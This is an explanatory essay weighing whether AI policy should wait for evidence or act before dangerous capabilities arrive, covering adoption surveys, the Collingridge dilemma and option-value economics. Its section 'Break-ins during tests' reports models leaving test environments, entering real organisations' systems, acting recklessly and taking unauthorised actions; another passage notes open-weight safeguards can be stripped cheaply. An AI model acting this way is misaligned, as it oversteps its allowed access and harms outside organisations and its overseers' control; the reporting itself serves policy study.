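# Whether AI policy should wait: the case that it is still early and the case for acting before capabilities arrive

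## What waiting means in AI policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy covers the laws, standards and public institutions that governments use to try to shape how people build and use AI. Much of the disagreement about it concerns timing. Some people prefer to wait and see, holding back new AI-specific rules until harms or clear evidence of risk appear. They argue that AI is still at an early stage, with few products and shallow use, and that legislators who write rules now have to guess at the problem. Others answer that safety research, testing methods, institutions and laws take years to build, so work that begins after dangerous systems exist will come too late.

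### Models, products and adoption

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. Each is a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connection strengths, or weights, determine its output for a given input. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on nominees from more than 30 countries, describes the process. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes (for text, usually a wrong guess at what comes next). This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the result, for instance by rewarding answers that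 people prefer. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

A capability is something a model can do, and it can exist and have effects before any product offers it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between a model and a product with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a product in which OpenAI combined several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A developer can also use a model only for its own work, which is called internal deployment, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

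Adoption comes later still. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines adoption as one person's or firm's decision to use a technology, and diffusion as the wider social process by which its use spreads. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, gives an example from law in which someone builds a better language model, someone else builds a legal research tool on top of it, and eventually law firms take up the tool in large numbers. These steps run at different speeds because people have to change their habits, and organisations their structure, before a tool is of much use to them. Narayanan and Kapoor point to electricity, whose productivity gains took nearly 40 years to show up after Edison's first central generating station because owners first had to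 redesign their factories around it. The claim that AI is "early" may therefore refer to capabilities, products or diffusion, and it can be true of one and false of another.

### Four policies called waiting

The most thorough form of waiting is to pass no new laws. At a conference in San Francisco in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "we don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations". According to Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*, Huang thinks market forces can manage the risks, and that companies should decline to release dangerous products and pause whenever they feel they are losing control. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, concede that developers have reputations to protect. But they argue that developers also have rivals to beat,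 and that markets handle badly the risks that fall on outsiders, such as risks to national security.

A less thorough form of waiting is to enforce existing law, so that the state acts, but with general tools. Hartley, in *AI regulation is coming to your state*, argues that most AI harms worth worrying about are already illegal as fraud, discrimination or defamation, whatever software the offender used. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level alone. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, trust the common law, which judges develop case by case. If an autonomous system causes an accident, a court can ask, as it always has, whether the design was defective, whether the warnings were adequate and whether the operator took care. Such liability mostly follows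 an injury, so its value as a safeguard depends on whether a court can repair the injury afterwards.

In 2026 the US government promoted this policy abroad. Nová reports in *USA tlačí na mírnější regulaci AI* that the presidential technology adviser Michael Kratsios presented the G20 countries with the "Carolina Principles", under which a government looks first to its existing laws and writes new ones only for situations those laws cannot handle. Washington also planned to press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). At home, the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* recommends that Congress temporarily stop the states from adding AI-specific rules and leave AI to existing legal principles in the meantime. Chisholm's *Before Regulating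 AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* restated the general position in October 2026.

Others use "waiting" to mean that governments should monitor now and legislate later. The policy analyst Dean Ball took this view in 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, when he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on future models capable of catastrophic harm. Ball wanted lawmakers to wait for clearer evidence of danger and then write a bill, preferably a federal one, based on that evidence. The monitoring this requires is done in the United States largely by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. According to the Washington Examiner, it serves as an "early alert system" and has agreements with most frontier AI companies to test their models before launch. The agreements are voluntary, so the system works only as long as the companies cooperate.

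The last version of waiting adopts process regulation now (duties to disclose, test, report or keep records) and postpones substantive regulation (limits on what developers may build or release). Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, supported its successor SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish how they manage severe risks. Winter and Bullock favour reporting duties, whistleblower protections and government capacity to test models, while "avoiding overregulation in the short term". People disagree about whether this counts as waiting. Hartley lists California's disclosure rules among the premature regulations that a wait-and-see approach would have avoided.

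These policies differ most in what a government learns while it waits. If it passes no law and monitors nothing, it learns what companies choose to publish and what goes visibly wrong. If it also enforces existing law, it learns the facts that come out in lawsuits, which Dickinson and Frazier consider one of the main advantages of relying on courts. Only monitoring and mandatory disclosure regularly inform officials about capabilities before anyone is harmed.

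### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The problem of when to control a new technology is much older than language models. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the best-known account of it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, firms and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car, whose design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause.

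In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), the policy writer Adam Thierer sees in this an implicit argument for controlling new technologies pre-emptively, while they are still manageable. Many scholars who cite the dilemma draw that lesson, but Collingridge himself proposed a different remedy. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* shows that he wanted societies to make choices they could correct, by keeping several technical options open, avoiding reliance on a few very large units, and preferring technologies that tolerate error.

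That advice does not settle whether AI policy should wait, because laws can become entrenched just as technologies can. Dickinson and Frazier warn that a new statute creates compliance businesses with an interest in keeping it. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, reply that deciding not to act also has lasting effects, and that lawmakers can revise a rule as they learn. They admit, however, that in practice governments keep rules more often than they revisit them.

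*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but often manageable. Regulators did well where a new product caused harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant. They also did well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where engineers could build in several layers of protection and a limited number of competent organisations ran the equipment. Control was harder where the technology was diffuse, expansive and loosely defined, a description that fits general-purpose AI fairly well. Regulation usually lagged behind and then caught up, which the article counts as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

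A related idea is the pacing problem, which is that law changes more slowly than technology. Thierer credits the best statement of it to Larry Downes, who wrote in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Thierer names three causes: inventors combine new tools into newer ones, the public quickly gets used to them and expects more, and governments have become less able to adapt. As a result, some rules go out of date and some new activities have no rules. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, describes governments in September 2026 as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting" while incidents involving AI agents multiplied.

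People draw opposite conclusions from the same gap. Rinehart argues that a widening gap is often a reason to wait, because a government that hurries to close it will probably regulate the wrong thing. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should start building capacity at once, because slow institutions need a head start. The Collingridge dilemma is that governments may never reach a point where they have both full knowledge and easy control. Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this the "evidence dilemma".

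### The two arguments as premises

The case for waiting has five premises.

- **W1.** AI products are few, and people use them shallowly.
- **W2.** Risk comes mainly from products in use, so few products mean little present risk.
- **W3.** By waiting, governments learn what needs regulating.
- **W4.** Rules written early tend to misfire.
- **W5.** Governments can act fast later, once the danger is clear.

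These premises imply that governments should hold back new AI-specific rules for now. The first two are meant to show that delay does little harm. Hartley calls today's generative AI "probably the least dangerous version that will ever exist", partly because critical infrastructure does not yet depend on it. (If later versions will be more dangerous, there is also more to prepare for.) W3 and W4 describe the benefit of delay, which economists call the option value of waiting. To support W4, Leicht recounts in *A Moving Target* how the drafters of the European Union's AI Act aimed first at finished systems and then at general-purpose models, only for developers to change their methods again. The argument also needs W5, because otherwise a government that waits may lose the option to act later. Ball defended W5 by recalling how the US government took control of much of economic and daily life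 within weeks during the pandemic.

The case for acting has three.

- **A1.** Dangerous capabilities may arrive soon.
- **A2.** Safety work has a long lead time, the time between starting it and being able to use it.
- **A3.** The warning interval, the time between evidence strong enough to trigger action and the harm itself, may be shorter than that lead time.

Work that starts on the day of a warning will be ready in time only if its lead time, the time it takes to complete, is no longer than the warning interval, the time between the warning and the harm. Otherwise, it has to start before the warning, by at least the difference between the two. If a reliable testing method took three years to develop and the warning came one year ahead of the harm, researchers would have to begin at least two years before anyone had convincing evidence that they needed it.

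Two of these premises are only that something "may" happen, so the argument also depends on a judgement that the harm is likely and grave enough to outweigh the drawbacks of starting early. It applies only to work that takes a long time, so it is not a reason to pass a restriction today that a legislature could pass just as well in a month.

The two cases are partly compatible. W1 is about products and A1 is about capabilities, so both would be true if the most dangerous models were running inside their developers' own companies. The sides disagree there over W2, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept because they think risks arise mainly when people deploy AI and much less while developers build it. W5 conflicts more directly with A2 and A3, though even here "acting fast" can mean two things. It can mean ordering a company to stop, which a government can do within a day, or putting a safety test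 in place, which a government can't do by order if nobody has invented the test.

Few people accept all of either case. Hartley, Rinehart and the economist John Cochrane, who appears in the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, are close to the case for waiting. Winter, Bullock, Dario Amodei (chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic) and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham are on the side of acting before capabilities arrive. The four economists and more than 200 others signed a July 2026 letter calling on policymakers to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" for AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026).

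Yet Hartley welcomes a narrow federal law that gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly but still hold that governments must regulate high-stakes uses as they arise. Ingham reports that Amodei warned in September 2026 of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months, but Amodei asked then for voluntary standards among the leading developers and a narrow exemption from competition law so that they could agree on them. Ball told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he has real concerns about where AI may lead, but that he opposes most regulation because he fears it could lock society into the outcome it wants to avoid.

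## Are AI products few, and does their number matter?

The first two premises of the case for waiting are that AI products are few and shallowly used (W1) and that risk comes mainly from products in use (W2). Surveys can test W1 fairly directly. W2 is about how harm happens, and several events in 2026 provide evidence about it.

### How many firms and people use AI

The US Census Bureau has surveyed businesses about AI every two weeks since September 2023. At first it asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it broadened the question to "any of its business functions", which includes lighter uses such as drafting emails, and reported use jumped. Allen (2026) calculates in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, that reported use more than doubled among manufacturers.

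Under the broader question, between 17% and 20% of firms reported using AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the Bureau's results, puts the share at 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025. Adoption has sped up, with about two points of that rise coming before early May and about five after it.

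The Bureau then changed its wording again because of an executive order. Since 19 October it has asked firms about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

The share of firms that use AI understates how many people work where AI is in use, because most firms are tiny. Allen reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56.2% of workers. These firms are also the most likely to use AI, and 40.7% of them did, by Willison's average of six surveys up to early October 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper based on a longer questionnaire, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026,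 or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. It also supports the claim that use is shallow, since 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the questionnaire.

Other researchers have surveyed different groups or used other measures. Allen compares the Census results with a survey of individual workers and an Atlanta Fed survey of executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) discusses a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries and the payment records of Ramp, a corporate spending platform.

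Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*. They had a language model score, from 1 to 5, the passages about AI in the annual reports that large US companies file with the securities regulator. The law forbids materially false statements in these reports. A company scored 4 if it used AI in production and expected explicit financial results from it, and 5 if AI was central to its strategy and operations.

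| Source | Period | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | Two weeks to 4 October 2026 | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6% of US firms |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | November 2025 to January 2026 | AI in a business function, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Allen, from a survey of individuals | November 2025 | Generative AI used for work | 41% of the workforce |
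| Allen, from a survey of executives | November 2025 | Working at a firm that has adopted AI | 78% of the workforce (54% for language models) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Published February 2026 | Executives say their firm actively uses AI | 69% of firms |
| Benaich, from Ramp's records | September 2026 | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% of businesses in Ramp's sample |
| Benaich, from McKinsey's survey | May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% of respondents' organisations |
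| Yu and colleagues | 2025 | A score of 4 or 5 | 21% of S&P 500 firms |

The results range from about a fifth to nearly nine-tenths, but they can all be right. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp's records cover only its own sample of businesses, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the records miss free tools and AI features inside other software. The S&P 500 figure leaves out companies that use AI in particular products or processes but don't yet emphasise any financial effect.

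Measures of how deeply AI is used agree much more closely, and they are low. In Allen's data, 12% of workers used generative AI daily. Executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, just under 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

Businesses are using AI more deeply, though, and adoption rates don't measure this. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and contractors, measured how many tokens (short pieces of text) ChatGPT produced for business customers. The total in March 2026 was about seven times the total in June 2025. Among firms that were already customers in June 2025, it was about four times as high, which accounts for about half of the overall increase. A survey would have missed that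 growth because it would have counted these firms as adopters throughout. More text isn't necessarily more value, but the increase suggests that the shallow use of 2025 is a poor guide to 2027.

### One model under many products

Whether AI products are few depends on what counts as a product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement. A website consulted for the index lists more than 600. The index is short by design, covering only agents that were prominent, open to the public, general-purpose and usable without programming skills by the end of 2025. This excludes specialised tools, such as those for legal analysis, and everything that companies use only internally. Thirteen of the 30 entries are business platforms, many of which let customers build their own agents, so one entry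 can represent many agents.

Nearly all of the 30 products run on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The number of products is therefore a poor measure of reach. If a model tends to obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, every product built on it may have the same weakness, however many there are. An outage or a bad update at one developer can also simultaneously affect all the products built on its models.

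Staufer and colleagues note that the concentration also helps evaluators, who can focus on a handful of models. But a test of the model alone misses whatever the product's maker has added, such as memory, tools and permission to act on a user's accounts. Staufer and colleagues found published safety evaluations of the complete agent for only four of the 30 products. They found no internal safety results for 25, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Some companies may run tests without publishing them, so these numbers don't measure how safe the products are.

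A count of AI products also doesn't show how many people use each one. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. A month later, PPC Land reported Alphabet's announcement that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The two figures can't be added together, because many people use both and a monthly total includes people who open an app once, but a list of AI products could include all of this use under just two entries.

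### The argument that risk follows deployment

Even if W1 is only partly true, risk might still grow with use (W2). The fullest argument for that view is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue that an advance in AI methods can be sudden but changes little in society until companies build applications and people adopt them, and that both steps are slow. They conclude that the speed of progress in methods is not directly relevant to its impact.

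AI applications develop slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. That process took over two decades because developers could not safely run it any faster.

Adoption is slow too. Factory owners took decades to profit from electricity because they had to find new ways to organise, hire and train workers, which they could do only by experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same pattern starting with generative AI. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used it, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it.

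They expect AI to spread most slowly where the stakes are highest. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for instance by predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. To show why, they describe a tool from the health software company Epic meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool had relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

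The sepsis tool is good evidence that complex models are hard to validate. But it reached patients despite its flaws, so slow diffusion did not protect them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that regulation often enforces the slowness they describe, as when the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. Since the delay is partly a result of rules, it is a weak reason for doing without them in fields that have no such regulator.

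Their argument has held up well so far for economic effects. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI. Adoption has also become easier to predict. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared firms' expectations with what they did six months later. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. A government that watched these figures would get some warning of any harm that grows with adoption. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defended the framework in July 2026, but said it might stop applying after a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

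### Harm without adoption

W2 requires both that economic change be slow and that harmful uses spread slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim the second for deliberate misuse. In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that only their argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion. They point out that an attacker has no organisation to reform first. A bank has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it can use a model, while a criminal may need only an account or a download.

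For misuse, they think the deciding factor is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They are fairly hopeful that defenders will, since programs that search software for flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years and have become mainly tools of defence. They therefore want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, before restricting models. But they don't expect the transition to be smooth, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. That is hard to reconcile with W2's "little present risk".

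Open-weight models shorten the delay further. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the frontier. Users can also remove the safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* cites research in which a few training examples were enough to do this, at a cost that could be as low as $200. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a government that waits for signs of misuse can prosecute the people responsible but can't take the model away from anyone else.

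AI may also pose risks before release. The Centre for Future Generations argues that even if a developer keeps a dangerous model private, someone may steal or leak it. Its example is LLaMA, a Meta model that spread without the company intending it. Narayanan doubts that an "intelligence explosion" is near, but wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement could upset the balance between human and AI control. He thinks regulating that closed loop would be better than limiting computing power. The loop would operate inside a developer's own research, before there was any product to count.

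Finally, adoption figures arrive late. Yu and colleagues published their figures for 2025 in November 2026, and the AI Agent Index stops in December 2025. Even the Census Bureau's quick surveys record use that became possible only after a model had been trained and a product built on it. Meanwhile, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates that the length of software task that models can complete doubles in less than four months. Late figures do no damage if the harm also comes late, as job losses would, but they are much less useful if a model can cause harm from the day it exists.

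### Break-ins during tests

Between July and September 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. OpenAI was the first, reporting on 21 July that models had left an isolated test environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), these models reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

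Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. Axios reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking because the purpose of the test required it. In August, CNN reported a similar case involving a Meta model, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

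None of these incidents depended on a customer. One of the models in Anthropic's first disclosure was an internal research model that the company did not intend for general release. An outside organisation suffered an intrusion even though that model was not a product, so W2 is false as a general rule.

A defender of W2 could reply that connecting a model to the internet is a form of deployment, and that these were ordinary mistakes in setting up a test, which existing law can deal with. The first point is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the link between risk and the number of products. The second covers only part of what happened. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave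 Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

The incidents were also slow to come to light. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR. Those records revealed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. Anthropic learned of it more than six months after it happened. A government waiting for visible harm would have waited at least as long, and would then have depended on the company to search its records again.

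### Weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026 the public learned of a capability in AI models that were not yet on sale. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, meaning the mathematical methods that keep messages, payments and passwords secret. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies said these were flaws in the underlying mathematics that had always existed and that posed no immediate threat to the public.

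Outsiders can't easily judge how serious the weaknesses are. The companies named no affected method, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish how they found the weaknesses. Three days earlier, on 2 December, US agencies had given differing accounts in two notices, which *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) compares. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone described the findings as a serious danger to the encryption that guards sensitive data.

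On either account, the risk depends little on adoption. A group that learned of a weakness in mathematics might exploit it with ordinary software, whether a billion people used the model that found it or only a few researchers did. Anthropic and OpenAI add that laboratories outside the United States also do AI research, so they may find the same weaknesses.

People who favour waiting can take some encouragement from how the companies behaved. They reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted officials about what to disclose, and moved up their own switch to new cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. This voluntary cooperation gave defenders a head start, but only because the developers who found the weaknesses were willing to report them. Defenders also had an alternative available, because the US standards agency NIST already had "post-quantum" standards, which are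 based on different mathematics and designed to resist quantum computers.

### Which risks depend on adoption

Low adoption is still good evidence about harms that grow with use. If AI makes unfair hiring decisions, displaces workers or misleads doctors, the damage depends on how many organisations rely on it and for what. W2 is roughly right about these harms, and business adoption grows predictably enough to give governments some time to respond.

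How much time regulators have to act varies by industry. In spring 2026, according to the Census Bureau, 39.7% of information firms and 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the rate at 50% to 60% for very large firms in information, professional services and finance. A financial regulator who relied on the national average would overestimate how much time is left. Consumer chatbots already have many users. If a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users harmed one in every 100,000 of them each week, that would be 12,000 people.

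Misuse, theft of models, accidents in testing and dangerous discoveries depend on what the strongest models can do, who has access to them, and how soon open-weight models can do the same. Business surveys don't cover any of these. A government can find out only by testing models itself or getting the information from the companies that build them.

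## The value of waiting to learn

According to W3, governments that wait will learn what needs regulating. Economists have studied how much such learning is worth and when it justifies delaying a decision. They first studied decisions about factories and forests, and since 2023 several have modeled AI regulation.

### Regulation as an option

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Suppose a company owns land on which it could build a factory. If it builds now and the price of its product falls, it can't get its money back. If it waits a year, it can see the price first and build only if the factory would be profitable. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* argues that firms can delay most business investments but can't undo them. A factory that looks slightly profitable today may therefore be worth postponing.

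Rinehart argues that regulators hold a similar option. They can act now or keep their authority in reserve, so when they weigh a rule's direct costs and benefits, they should also count the flexibility they would lose by adopting it. Rinehart thinks waiting is reasonably safe because regulators already have other tools, such as consumer protection law and product recalls. For risks to humanity's survival, he holds that "detection is more important than prevention". Detection requires someone to look for the danger, so for these risks his argument supports monitoring now rather than simply leaving AI alone.

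The comparison with finance is weak because a government's possible loss from waiting isn't limited in the same way. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper on when firms should deploy AI, repeats a warning from earlier management research that a chance to decide later is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act, a limited possible loss and a meaningful decision left to make. A company that doesn't build its factory loses at most the profit it would have made, but when a government postpones a rule, the technology keeps developing and spreading in the meantime.

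### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

In environmental economics, the same reasoning began as an argument for caution. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when development is permanent and its consequences are not yet known. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

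Arrow and Fisher gave the name quasi-option value to what such planners overlook. The OECD defines it as the value of the information that comes from delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that it is formally the same as the value of a real option. Let B₀ be the future benefit of leaving the land alone and B₁ the future benefit of developing it. The value of keeping the choice open is then

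E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where E stands for the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The left-hand term is what planners can expect if they learn the truth and then pick the better course. The right-hand term is what they can expect if they pick now, on averages alone.

The difference is never negative, but it can be zero. Fisher points out that postponing a decision has value only if the planner learns in the meantime, and that the information has value only if the planner can still act on it. This is the formal reason W3 depends on W5.

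Economists have since debated how general the result is. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it holds more widely than most had recognised, though it can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that irreversibility lowers the value of a project, but that an irreversible project with large enough benefits should still go ahead.

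The theory favours whichever course is easier to undo, but in AI policy both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. A company can't recover what it spent complying with a rule that later proves pointless, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, add that schools may be unable to give up language models even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

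The economist Charles Sims writes that in environmental policy, the irreversible costs of acting often matter more than the irreversible damage from waiting. Sims revisits that result for cases with a tipping point, beyond which damage becomes permanent. For AI, the balance probably varies from rule to rule. A government could drop a reporting duty for a few large developers next year with little loss, but a licensing system that reshaped the whole industry would be much harder to undo. The argument for waiting to learn is therefore stronger against substantive regulation, such as licensing, than against process regulation, such as reporting duties.

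### A worked example

Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of being real and would do harm worth 100 if nobody prevented it. A rule that costs 10 would prevent all of the harm if the government adopted it now. Acting now therefore costs 10 in all, whether or not the danger is real.

The government could instead wait, learn the truth and pay for the rule only if the danger is real. By then it may be too late to prevent some of the harm. If *e* is the share of the harm that late action still prevents, the expected cost of waiting is

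0.2 × (10 + 100 × (1 − *e*)).

If late action works perfectly (*e* = 1), waiting costs 2, which is 8 less than acting now. That saving is the option value of waiting. If late action prevents half the harm (*e* = 0.5), waiting costs 12 and acting now is cheaper. The two cost the same at *e* = 0.6.

This assumes that the warning always arrives in time. Suppose instead that it has only a 50% chance of doing so, and that acting after a timely warning prevents 90% of the harm. If the danger is real, the total cost is 20 with a timely warning (10 for the rule and 10 in remaining harm) and 100 without one. The average is 60, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × 60 = 12. Acting now is again cheaper, even though acting after a timely warning would prevent most of the harm.

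The early rule may also work poorly. If a rule written today would prevent only half the harm, acting now costs 10 + 0.2 × 50, or 20. With reliable warnings, waiting then costs less unless *e* is below 0.1. Even if half the warnings come too late, waiting costs only 12.

Each number stands for something that people in AI policy dispute. The numbers change one at a time in the table. In the first three rows, late action prevents half the harm.

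| Number in the example | What people dispute | When waiting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the rule (10) | What a rule costs in compliance, lost products and lost flexibility | Above 12.5 |
| Chance that the danger is real (0.2) | Whether dangerous capabilities will arrive soon (A1) | Below about 17% |
| Unprevented harm (100) | How grave the harm would be | Below 80 |
| Share that late action prevents (*e*) | How long safety work takes (A2) and how fast governments can act (W5) | Above 0.6 |
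| Chance of a timely warning, if *e* is 0.9 | Whether the warning interval is long enough (A3) | Above 62.5% |
| Share that the early rule prevents (all) | Whether early rules misfire (W4) | Unless *e* is below 0.1, if the early rule prevents only half |

Whether waiting is better depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, waiting would be better only if late action prevented at least 96% of it. Two people could therefore agree on everything else in the table and still reach opposite conclusions because one is thinking of a catastrophe and the other of biased hiring software.

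The example also leaves out cheaper steps a government could take while it waits. Suppose a monitoring programme costs 1 and raises the chance of a timely warning from 50% to 90%, with *e* still at 0.9. Waiting then costs 5.6, or 6.6 including the programme, compared with 10 for acting now and 12 for waiting without the programme. Tewari similarly finds that when AI is improving fast, a small pilot can be better for a firm than either full deployment or doing nothing, as long as what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

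### Learning by use and learning over time

In the example, the government learns the truth just by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann pointed out in 1985 that this isn't always possible. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, and in such cases the chance to learn is a reason to start. Biologists, however, can study whether a forest's plants have medicinal uses without anyone cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought environmental questions were usually like the forest example, but stressed that the research still costs money and someone has to decide to do it.

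Economic models of AI are about how fast society should adopt it. In these models, delay means slowing the technology down rather than postponing rules, and slowing it down would usually require regulation.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns as time passes, however much AI it uses. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one, by Bayes' rule. They prove that adoption should be gradual, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

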